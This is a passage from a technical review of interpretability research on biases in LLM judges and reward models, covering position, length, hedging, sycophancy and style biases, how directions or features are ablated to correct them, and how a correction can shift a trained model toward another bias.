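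The architecture makes position bias possible, but training determines how strong it is and which components produce it. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked the attention heads in their judges and removed the top-ranked ones, which reduced position bias by 33% to 54%. Removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others, so these heads seem to respond to order in general rather than to something specific to the first benchmark.

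This is the clearest causal result about a known bias inside judges. Swap tests can measure the bias without confusing it with differences in answer quality, the experiment has a sensible control, and the result holds on new data. But roughly half of the bias remained, so other components must cause the rest.

Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, looked for such heads in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model chose the better investment of two companies, given only their names or ticker symbols. The researchers tested all 306 ordered pairs of 18 large American companies, varied the criterion, the wording and the kind of adviser the model was told to be, and collected 73,440 answers in total.

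With a neutral instruction, listing a company first raised its probability of being chosen by 62 to 83 percentage points in the smallest model, depending on the criterion. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the effect was about two points or less for eight of the ten criteria, but 28 points for risk. Position bias could also reappear when the instructions changed. For growth, the largest model showed no bias under the neutral instruction, but it favoured the company listed second by 49 points when told that it was a conservative adviser.

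To find the heads responsible, the researchers set each one to zero and measured the change in the gap between the two companies' scores. Five heads in each of the smaller models and 13 in the largest mattered across all criteria and both wordings. Most were in the middle or later layers. Of the heads flagged for either wording, about 40% to 46% were flagged for both.

This is weaker evidence than Mukherjee and Sitaram's. A head that carries facts about the companies would also change the gap between the companies' scores, even if it had nothing to do with order. Dimino and colleagues don't compare their heads with random ones or test whether removing the heads makes the model less biased. Choosing between two company names also differs considerably from judging two written answers, because the prompt contains nothing to evaluate.

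### Removing length

For length, Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction instead of a set of heads. They trained a probe to predict length from each judge's activations and used its weights as the direction. Removing this direction changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, meaning the judges now slightly favoured shorter answers.

Agreement with human labels stayed the same. If length bias had caused many of the judges' mistakes, removing it should have corrected some of them, at least on benchmarks where the longer answer is usually worse. Perhaps length was not the main cause. The removal may also have corrected some verdicts and made others wrong. A direction that predicts length probably also captures how much information an answer contains, which seems to be what GPT-4 favored in Hu and colleagues' tests.

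Ablating a direction can remove a judge's measured bias without improving its performance. Researchers should therefore report both, as Mukherjee and Sitaram do.

They also steered the judges along their bias directions, which changed the verdict in about 67% of cases. Directions from one judge could also shift another judge's score, although each judge represents the bias in its own coordinates. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that the directions in three models were partially similar.

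### Attribution and cause

Removing components one at a time is slow, because the judge has to run again for each one. Direct logit attribution is a popular shortcut that needs only one run. Each component adds its output to a running total, which the last step converts into scores for the possible verdicts. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the direct contribution of component $c$ to the verdict "A" over "B" is

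$$o_c\cdot(w_A-w_B)$$

where $o_c$ is the component's output and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights that produce the scores for "A" and "B".

The shortcut leaves out any effect a component has through later components. Suppose an early head detects that the first answer is longer. The head directly adds 0.1 to A's lead, and a later component reads the head's output and adds another 0.9. Attribution assigns 0.1 to the head and 0.9 to the later component. But removing the head also removes the signal that the later component reads, so the whole 1.0 disappears. In this example, 90% of the head's effect is indirect.

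Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked the components of real judges by attribution and again by how much removing them changed the verdict. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.31, and it was below 0.5 for 95% of the judges. Attribution was strongest at layer 30, while removal had its largest effect at layer 18. About 82% of the biased effect was indirect, and more of it passed through the judges' MLP blocks, which process each position separately, than through attention.

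This affects how much weight to give studies that rely on attribution. Dimino and colleagues concluded that position bias builds up in the middle and later layers, based on attribution and on readings of which company the model preferred at each layer. Those readings suggested that the 7-billion-parameter model slightly favoured the second company, but its answers under the neutral instruction favoured the first by 23 to 83 points. Their tests of individual heads don't share this weakness, because they ran the model again after removing each head.

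### Self-preference

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to steer a judge away from choosing its own writing. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 news articles, and Llama then chose between the summaries. The researchers treated the majority vote of three other models as the right answer. They sorted Llama's choices into three groups: wrongly choosing its own summary, rightly choosing its own, and rightly choosing GPT-3.5's. They dropped pairs where changing the order of the summaries changed the verdict.

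The steering vectors were made in two ways. The simpler method subtracts the average activations on biased choices from the average on unbiased ones. The other starts with an arbitrary vector and adjusts it to make the desired choice more likely and the biased one less likely. Both methods were tested with each summary's author labelled and with the author hidden. The table shows the percentage of choices in each group that changed, with fine-tuning for comparison.

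| Intervention | Wrongly chose own | Rightly chose own | Rightly chose GPT-3.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, authors labelled | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Average difference, authors hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Optimised vector, authors labelled | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 11 | 8 |

An ideal intervention would change every choice in the first group and none in the other two. Three of the four vectors changed 97% of the biased choices, but they also changed many correct ones.

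The first row shows that, after steering, Llama chose GPT-3.5's summary in 97% of the cases where it had wrongly chosen its own, 93% of the cases where its own was better, and 80% of the cases where it had already correctly chosen GPT-3.5's. It chose GPT-3.5's summary nearly always, whichever was better, so the vector had replaced Llama's preference for its own summaries with a preference against them. The optimised vector with hidden authors was less one-sided, but it changed about half of the correct choices, as random choice would. Fine-tuning corrected only half of the biased choices but changed far fewer correct ones.

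Some of the figures may be mislabelled. The researchers also tried a prompt that warned Llama about self-preference, and their table shows that it changed none of Llama's wrong choices of its own summary but all of the right ones. It is hard to see how a warning could do that. If the figures for correct choices are actually the percentages that stayed the same, the warning had little effect. That reading would also make sense of the results with labelled authors, where the optimised vector would have changed about a fifth of the choices in every group. The text confirms that the figures for the average-difference vectors are the percentages that changed.

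Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that the unwanted changes mean self-preference involves several directions or is not linear. They also name order bias as a possible source of interference. Alternatively, many of the "biased" choices may have been ordinary mistakes, like most of the apparent self-preference in the later null-model study by Roytburg and Bozoukov, who both worked on this study too. A vector built from such cases would partly represent being wrong or unsure, so there is no reason to expect that applying it would leave correct choices unchanged.

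### One judge, two output formats

A judge can also contradict itself when only the form of the reply changes. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

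The researchers looked for the cause in five open models: Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Llama 3.1 8B. The models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, whether one sentence followed from another, how similar two sentences were, how good an answer from RewardBench was, and how positive a Yelp review was. They did each task in two versions, giving a rating in one and a label, such as "Yes" or "No", in the other.

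For each version, they looked for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for the output. They used pairs of matched prompts, one that should get a high rating and one that should get a low rating. The importance of a connection from one component to another is roughly

$$(S_{\text{high}}-S_{\text{low}})\cdot\nabla R$$

$S$ is the sender's output on each prompt, and $\nabla R$ is how much the expected rating would change if the receiver's input changed slightly. Unlike direct logit attribution, this estimate includes effects that pass through later components. Because it is an approximation, the researchers checked it by patching. They started with the activations from one prompt and set the most important connections to their values from the other prompt. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, patching 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the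 difference in rating, while patching random connections recovered almost none.

Feldhus and colleagues use "latent evaluator" for the part that the rating and label circuits share, and "task formatters" for the remaining parts. On the grammar task, Gemma 3 12B had three attention heads in the shared part, nine used only for ratings and five used only for labels. On this account, the judge computes one judgement in its middle and later layers, separate branches turn it into a number or a word, and the contradictions arise in those branches.

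If the shared part is specifically for judging, removing it should harm judgement more than general knowledge. Removing its connections step by step made ratings collapse on every task tested in the models other than Gemma 3 12B. The table shows percent accuracy on multiple-choice clinical knowledge questions after the researchers set either the whole shared part or an equally large random set of components to zero.

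| Model | Intact | Shared part removed | Random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78 | 48 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 47 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79 | 82 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79 | 18 | 56 |

In four of the models, removing the shared part did no more harm than removing random components, and in three of them it did much less. But the two smaller models lost about 30 points, so their evaluators are hardly separate from knowledge. The random sets match the shared part in size and type of component but not in depth, so they may include early-layer components that every task needs. That would make the shared part look more specialised than it is.

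Gemma 3 12B is the exception. Removing its shared part lowered accuracy on clinical knowledge below the 25% expected from guessing, and far below the random control. Removing just its three shared heads lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 points on clinical knowledge, algebra and physics, while removing three random heads had no effect. This model seems to use the same components to judge and to answer questions. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma doesn't show this pattern on these questions, so neither model family nor size alone explains it.

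In the most direct test of the theory, the researchers tried to transfer a judgement from one format to the other. They recorded the shared part's activations on a prompt that should get five stars, then copied them into a label prompt whose answer should be "No". If the shared part carries the judgement, the answer should become "Yes". In Qwen2.5 7B, the answer changed to "Yes" for at least 99% of pairs on four of the five tasks, and for 66% on the fifth, Yelp reviews.

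The transfer mostly failed in the other four models. Of their 19 combinations of model and task, 11 had success rates below 10%, and only two had rates above 90%. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters, which they think do not always work with activations from another format. For example, the transfer usually failed when the label prompt offered three competing labels. The failures could also mean that the judgement takes a different form in each format, which would contradict the theory. The researchers consider this less likely, partly because steering along a single direction in the shared part still changed the output.

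The transfer test can't count against the theory of a shared evaluator if success is taken as support for it and failure is attributed to an overly sensitive formatter. For now, the evidence that one judgement determines the output in both formats is strong for Qwen2.5 7B and inconclusive for the other models.

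## Finding and removing biases inside reward models

A reward model avoids the problem of output formats because it always returns a single number. That number is usually a weighted sum of the activations at the last position of the last layer:

$$r=w\cdot h+b$$

The reward head consists of the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. If researchers change $h$, they can calculate exactly how far the score will move. Many leading reward models also have public weights. Developers train other models on reward model scores, so correcting a reward model can change what those other models learn to write.

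In 2024, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann trained SAEs on a 7-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model). They found features with a large effect on the reward, and could exploit some of them to make bad answers score well. But the features didn't account for all the differences in reward.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the SAE into the reward model itself. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded the layers above it, and attached a reward head directly to the SAE's features. They then trained the head and the lower layers on a standard set of about 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is

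$$r=\sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. If a feature has a value of 2 and a weight of 0.3, it adds exactly 0.6 to the score. Lowering its weight changes the scores of only those answers in which it is active.

The arithmetic is exact, but the explanation can be hard to use. The 8-billion-parameter version has 65,536 features, of which up to 192 are active at once, and GPT-4o writes their descriptions. One feature with a positive weight is described as "calculations and programming". Two answers to the same maths question would probably both activate it, so it does little to explain why one scores higher. The method also works only on reward models built this way, so it can't be used to audit one that is already in use.

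### Removing a direction

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for biases in five existing reward models. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and are built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The Llama version is the one in which Wang and colleagues found a preference for triple spaces. The fourth model comes from the Allen Institute for AI and is also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is older, from 2023, and is built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

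For each bias, the researchers collected examples with and without a property, such as long and short answers to the same question. They subtracted the average last-layer activations of one group from those of the other and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed this direction from the activations before the reward head used them:

$$p=\frac{\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}}{\lVert\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}\rVert},\qquad h'=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

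With $\alpha=1$, this is the same as the ablation used on judges. In the example there, removing the direction $(0.6,0.8)$ changed the activations from $(1,2)$ to $(-0.32,0.24)$. If the reward head has $w=(2,1)$ and $b=0$, the reward falls from 4 to −0.4. This fall of 4.4 is the removed component, 2.2, times the head's weight along the direction, $w\cdot p=2$.

With a linear reward head, removing the whole direction always makes the two groups' average rewards equal on the examples used to find it, because the difference between their average activations lies entirely along $p$. The bias disappearing on those examples is therefore no evidence of success. Better tests are whether the bias also shrinks on new examples and whether the reward model can still distinguish good answers from bad ones.

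### Length bias changes sign

Fein and colleagues used school maths problems to test for length bias with correctness held fixed. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect answer for each, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should score the correct answer higher than the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the original or the expanded version. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer higher, in percent.

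| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward longer answers. It can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, but it usually picks the correct one when it is much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and the Allen Institute's model scores 25 points lower when the correct answer is long. Fein and colleagues think efforts to remove length bias from the training data overcorrected.

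Removing the direction closes most of the gap for four of the models. Their accuracy on short answers barely changes, except for DeBERTa's, which falls by 3.7 points. The gain for the Llama-based Skywork model is not statistically significant.

Despite the reversal, all five models still tended to give longer answers higher rewards on RewardBench 2, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer four. The Allen Institute's model also favoured length in JudgeBiasBench. A possible explanation for the difference is that the newer models reward extra information but penalise padding, as GPT-4 seemed to in Hu and colleagues' tests. Some of the long maths answers may also contain new mistakes, since a fairly small model wrote them.

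Removing the direction raised the Allen Institute model's correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.37 to 0.44. A correction can therefore reduce length bias on one measure and increase it on another, so anyone who reports a length bias in a reward model needs to say which answers they measured it on.

### Hedged answers

The next test compared plain answers, such as "The answer is 12", with hedged ones, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". An evaluator that can identify the correct answer should score it above an incorrect one, even when only the correct answer is hedged. Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The loss ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

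The reward models also scored confident answers above hedged ones when both were wrong. On multiple-choice maths questions, the Llama-based Skywork model gave the hedged wrong answer the higher score only 0.7% of the time. Training a language model on such scores would teach it to sound sure when it is wrong.

Removing the uncertainty direction reduced the average accuracy loss to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. It also showed that the reward models had some information about whether they were right. On PlausibleQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the Llama-based Skywork model had preferred the plain version of a correct answer 98.8% of the time on questions it could answer and 87.2% on questions it couldn't. After the correction, these figures were 74.3% and 23.1%. The drawback is that the corrected model now prefers the hedged version about a quarter of the time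 on questions it can answer, even though a plain correct answer is better.

The strength of the correction also matters. In a related test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether the label a reward model preferred matched its own accuracy. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred label and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen3 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based Skywork model. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation was close to zero for both.

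### Option order and model style

The order of options listed in a question may affect a reward model's score, even though the model can't favour an answer for being the first of two. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A and D and measured how much accuracy varied. On the maths questions, the standard deviation across positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and between 7.6 and 17.2 for the newer models. For the newer models, it was smaller on MMLU, at 0.8 to 5.3 points.

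Removing the position directions cut DeBERTa's variation on the maths questions to 4.3 points, but the newer models improved by three points at most, and one didn't improve at all. The researchers classify position as a bias that a linear correction can fix, but that description fits DeBERTa far better than the models people would use today.

They also tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they measured the answer's probability under one language model compared with the median of nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5 7B (correlations of 0.18 to 0.37).

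The reward models may favour Qwen-like answers for their style or because those answers are better, since the test doesn't hold quality fixed. There is also little sign that reward models favour the language model they were built on. The two built on Llama 3.1 8B had correlations of 0.11 and 0.19 with that model's style, almost the same as the 0.10 and 0.17 for the two built on Qwen3.

### Biases that resist a linear fix

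Fein and colleagues classify length, uncertainty and position as low-complexity biases, whose main signal lies along one or a few directions, and sycophancy and model style as high-complexity biases.

In their sycophancy test, the user suggests an answer, as in "I think the answer is 15". Reward models gave the highest score to a wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without one. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this in most cases, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions. On a set of reasoning tasks, the rate at which the Qwen3 8B model accepted wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. On questions it would otherwise have got wrong, the rate at which it accepted correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

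This failure may be due more to how sycophancy is defined than to how complex its representation is. Agreeing with the user is only a fault when the user is wrong, so a correction that treats all agreement alike will remove some justified agreement. Length doesn't have this problem in this test, because the researchers held correctness constant.

As further evidence for the two groups, the researchers trained a classifier to detect each bias, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. For length in the Allen Institute's model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so almost all the linear information about length lay along one direction. For sycophancy, the classifier had to separate agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones, and its AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77 even before a direction was removed.

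The results for style are less clear. The first classifier had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction lowered this to between 0.53 and 0.62. Style was therefore removed at least as completely as length was in the smallest Skywork model, where the AUC was still 0.77 after removal. The argument for calling style complex is mostly that it is mixed up with content, rather than that the attempt to remove it failed.

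The corrections reduced general accuracy only slightly. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Among the newer models, the Allen Institute's lost the most, at 1.9 points. However, the formal test for harm was lenient, since it allowed a loss of up to five points, roughly the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard.

The practical benefit is also uncertain for newer models. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to new maths problems, removing length raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of this gain came from DeBERTa, and accuracy for the other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. Their rewards had almost no correlation with length among ordinary answers to the same problem, so there was little to correct.

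### Features, neurons and the reward head

Three other groups looked for biases in different parts of the reward model. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suppressed SAE features that respond to formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) changed individual neurons, which are single numbers computed within a layer. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edited the reward head.

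All three used RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy part, both answers have the same style in the Normal part, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard part. The table gives changes in percentage points. The rows aren't directly comparable because the groups tested different reward models.

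| Method | Data used to find the bias | Effect on Hard | Cost to general accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features (six models) | 500 answers with and without markdown | +7.3 | −5.1 on Easy, −1.0 on Normal |
| Neurons (two models) | 500 RewardBench examples | +1.9 and −0.8 | +0.6 and −0.1 on RM-Bench overall |
| Reward head (five models) | 66,850 preference pairs and controlled rewrites | +8.3 | Limited during tuning |

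Sun and colleagues used SAEs that another group had trained on Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked features by how strongly and consistently each responded to markdown, then set the top ten to zero. One of these features was active on the double asterisks that mark bold text. Its automatically generated description was "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", which does not mention the asterisks.

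If the method had removed all influence of style, accuracy would be the same on Easy and Hard. The intervention reduced the average gap between them by about 30%, from 41.9 points to 29.5. Part of the remaining gap may be due to length, since RM-Bench's elaborate answers are also longer and the ten features were chosen for markdown alone.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations at each chosen layer. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and they concluded that effective debiasing needs an SAE. But they subtracted the same vector from every answer, including those with no formatting to remove. In one Skywork model, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on Easy and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on Hard. The model now strongly preferred plain answers, which looks like overcorrection. Fein and colleagues also used average differences,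 but removed only as much of the direction as each answer contained, and their models kept their accuracy.

Shinoda and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with one of five measures: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They fixed each of these neurons at its median value, so that its activity no longer differed between answers. They fixed 21,500 neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, but only 1,900 in FsfairX. Behavioural tests had already measured FsfairX's bias towards bold text.

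The effects were small. Subtracting a penalty for each character improved FsfairX more, raising its overall accuracy on RM-Bench from 71.3% to 73.0%, although its accuracy on the Easy part fell by six points. The neuron method did better in one downstream test, in which Llama 3 8B was trained on preferences labelled by GRM. Llama won 50.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons when GRM was corrected with the neuron method, 47.5% when GRM was uncorrected and 40.2% when it was corrected with the length penalty.

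Most of these neurons were in early layers. Sun and colleagues also found most of their formatting features early, in layers 1 to 3, but they searched only the first ten layers, where the borrowed SAEs still worked well. Shinoda and colleagues searched the whole model. Reward models therefore seem to register surface properties early, though this doesn't show where those properties start to affect the score.

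Liu, Miao and colleagues trained an SAE with one feature assigned in advance to each of seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each attribute, they found the direction $c$ in which activations varied along with the feature, and removed some of it from the head's weights:

$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot c}{c\cdot c}\,c$$

With $\lambda=1$, this gives the same scores as removing $c$ from the activations, so it is Fein and colleagues' operation with the direction chosen differently. A feature that detects an attribute well doesn't necessarily supply the right direction for removing it. When Liu, Miao and colleagues used the SAE's decoder directions instead of $c$, the average gain on each of three benchmarks was at most 0.6 points, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 points for $c$.

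For each new dataset, the method uses the answers and their scores, but not people's preferences, to choose which attributes to correct. Combining several corrections raised accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one had at least as much formatting. A rule that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this set, because it contains only cases where a bias toward longer answers hurts. Accuracy on it therefore can't show whether the corrections removed the bias or reversed it, though the researchers limited the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs when they set $\lambda$.

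### When correcting one bias feeds another

These methods mostly test a correction on existing answers, but a model trained on the corrected scores will write different ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that a correction can pass every test on existing answers and still push the trained model towards a different bias.

Training usually rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. The ideal result of this trade-off is

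$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. Suppose the reward depends only on length and confidence, with weights $g$, and both are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Training then shifts their averages by $\Sigma g/\beta$.

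As an invented example, let both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, because hedges make answers longer and less confident. With $\beta=1$, the results are:

| Reward model | Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Length corrected | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The correction sets the weight on length to zero and leaves the weight on confidence unchanged, yet the trained model's confidence rises twice as much as it did under the original reward. Rewarding length had encouraged hedging, which held confidence down. An auditor who checked only the two weights would see that the length bias was gone and the weight on confidence was the same, and would miss the larger rise in confidence.

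If the correlation were +0.5 instead, the same correction would reduce the shift in confidence from 1.5 to 1.0. The outcome depends on how the features correlate in the model being trained, which tests on a fixed set of answers don't measure. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct cases with identical results on the audit data in which the correction succeeds, shifts the bias elsewhere or makes the trained model worse. Even knowing the true quality of every audited answer wouldn't distinguish these cases.

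They also trained Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from the Llama-based Skywork model, with and without a penalty for length. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Without the penalty, training changed none of these measures. The rise in confidence is plausible because the reward model scores hedged answers lower, so cutting hedges both raises the reward and reduces the length penalty. But the rise is small and can hardly explain the whole loss of accuracy, so the penalty may also have cut useful content. Multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy did not clearly change.

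Shinoda and colleagues' results may include a milder example. When they trained Gemma 2 9B on preferences labelled by GRM, adding a length penalty made its answers 22% shorter, but the average number of exclamation marks per answer rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

An audit can also mislead by pooling answers to different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues retested an earlier correction for length that reduced the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model has to choose between, the rewards of three of the four newer models correlated more strongly with length after the correction than before it, and now favoured short answers. The retest also included Fein and colleagues' method, which improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models. For the fifth, the Allen Institute's model, answers chosen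 after the correction won only 46.2% of comparisons with those chosen before it.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend using both the original and corrected reward models to train at least two different starting models, or to select from their answers, and then measuring the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. This test can rule out a shift only among the features it measures. Concept extraction could help because it can compare the answers of two trained models without a list of suspected differences.

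## What it takes to trust an extracted axis

Suppose concept extraction finds that a judge prefers answers that open with a compliment, with a delta win-rate of 11 points for the judge and 4 for people. Before anyone acts on this, the name has to describe the feature correctly, length can't fully explain the effect, and a second run has to find the same axis. If developers want to correct the judge, the compliments themselves also have to change its verdicts, on more than one set of prompts. Each of the usual tests checks only some of these conditions.

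| Criterion | Error it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the label | A name that fits only the examples used to write it | Whether the feature has anything to do with verdicts |
| Predictiveness beyond length | Axes that merely stand in for word count | Whether the judge responds to the axes or to something that accompanies them |
| Recovery of known biases | A method too weak to find large, familiar biases | How often it reports biases that don't exist |
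| Recovery of planted biases | The same weakness, with no doubt about the right answer | Whether natural biases are as easy to find |
| Causal effect against a random control | A correlation without influence, or an effect that any disturbance would have | Whether the judge relies on the same thing in ordinary use |
| Stability across seeds, data and embedding models | An axis that is an accident of one training run | Whether a stable axis matters to the judge |
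| Transfer to new tasks | A preference specific to one set of prompts | What happens on tasks that nobody has tested |

### Names that pass too easily

Fidelity is easier to achieve than it sounds. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on untrained language models with random weights. In many settings, the automatic descriptions of these features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. This is possible because even a random network's activations depend on the words in its input, so a feature can track a particular word.

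Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. One of their baselines fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder's. A third trained the decoder's directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. On a test of whether editing features changes a model's output in the intended way, the baselines scored 0.73 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

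The third baseline is less random than it sounds, because a direction at the 0.8 limit has a learned component of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$. Even so, the results show that neither a good name nor a successful edit is strong evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. A researcher who steers a judge with an SAE feature should compare it with both a feature from a partly random SAE and the random directions that Xu and colleagues used.

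The preference studies give a similar reason for caution. When Movva and colleagues used raw embedding coordinates instead of SAE features, 40% of the coordinates received names that passed, compared with 61% of the SAE features. The SAE features do better, but coordinates that nobody trained to be individually meaningful still pass fairly often. Neither Movva and colleagues nor Wedgwood and colleagues report results for a partly random SAE, which would be a closer comparison.

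The choice of test pairs matters too. Wedgwood and colleagues checked each name on 100 pairs where the feature was strong, but computed its delta from every pair where it was active, which is about 3,500 pairs for an average feature. Suppose a name is right for 90% of the strongest tenth of those pairs and no better than a guess for the rest. It would pass the test easily, but over all the active pairs it would be right only

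$$0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.5=54\%$$

of the time, and the delta would mostly describe something else. Movva and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing their test pairs at random from all the active ones.

### One company's models at every step

In the judge study, OpenAI's gpt-5.1 named the features and was also one of the three judges. OpenAI also made gpt-5-mini, which checked the names, and the model that produced the embeddings.

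This overlap can give a real preference the wrong name, though it can't create a preference, because the SAE and the naming model never see the verdicts. Suppose the naming and checking models both tend to call long, orderly answers "concrete". The name would pass the check, and the study would report a judge's preference for orderly answers as a preference for concreteness. The Claude and Gemini judges don't remove this risk, since their deltas use the same names. A checking model from another company would help if it didn't share the tendency, but a sample of human checks would be safer.

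Movva and colleagues had three outside researchers rate the descriptions of 47 features. By the median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. However, the researchers did not assess whether the descriptions matched the features' values. The comparison with annotators' own explanations again relied on an OpenAI model to decide what counted as a match.

### SAEs for known and unknown concepts

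*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the evaluation that Peng and colleagues cite as a negative result on detecting known concepts. One of the evaluation's 113 tasks was to tell whether a headline had appeared on a front page.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help a researcher who already has five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and who uses whichever does best on validation data. This design avoids the bias in favor of SAEs that would come from trying many and reporting the best one. With SAE probes added to the options, the researcher would have picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on test data fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. On eight datasets whose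 test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

Peng and colleagues reply that errors matter less in discovery because a researcher can catch them later. Once an SAE has suggested "opens with a compliment", the researcher can have every pair annotated for compliments and stop using the feature. A feature that misses half of all compliments detects them poorly but can still suggest the hypothesis.

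The argument is good, but it relies on someone doing the annotation. Movva and colleagues did this for 12 concepts, using gpt-5-mini to annotate 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Wedgwood and colleagues took their deltas from the feature values, so any mismatch between a feature and its name remains in their results.

Kantamneni and colleagues also weaken the distinction between known and unknown concepts. SAEs at first looked useful for spotting spurious correlations and faulty datasets, which is close to discovering unknown concepts, but simpler methods gave similar results.

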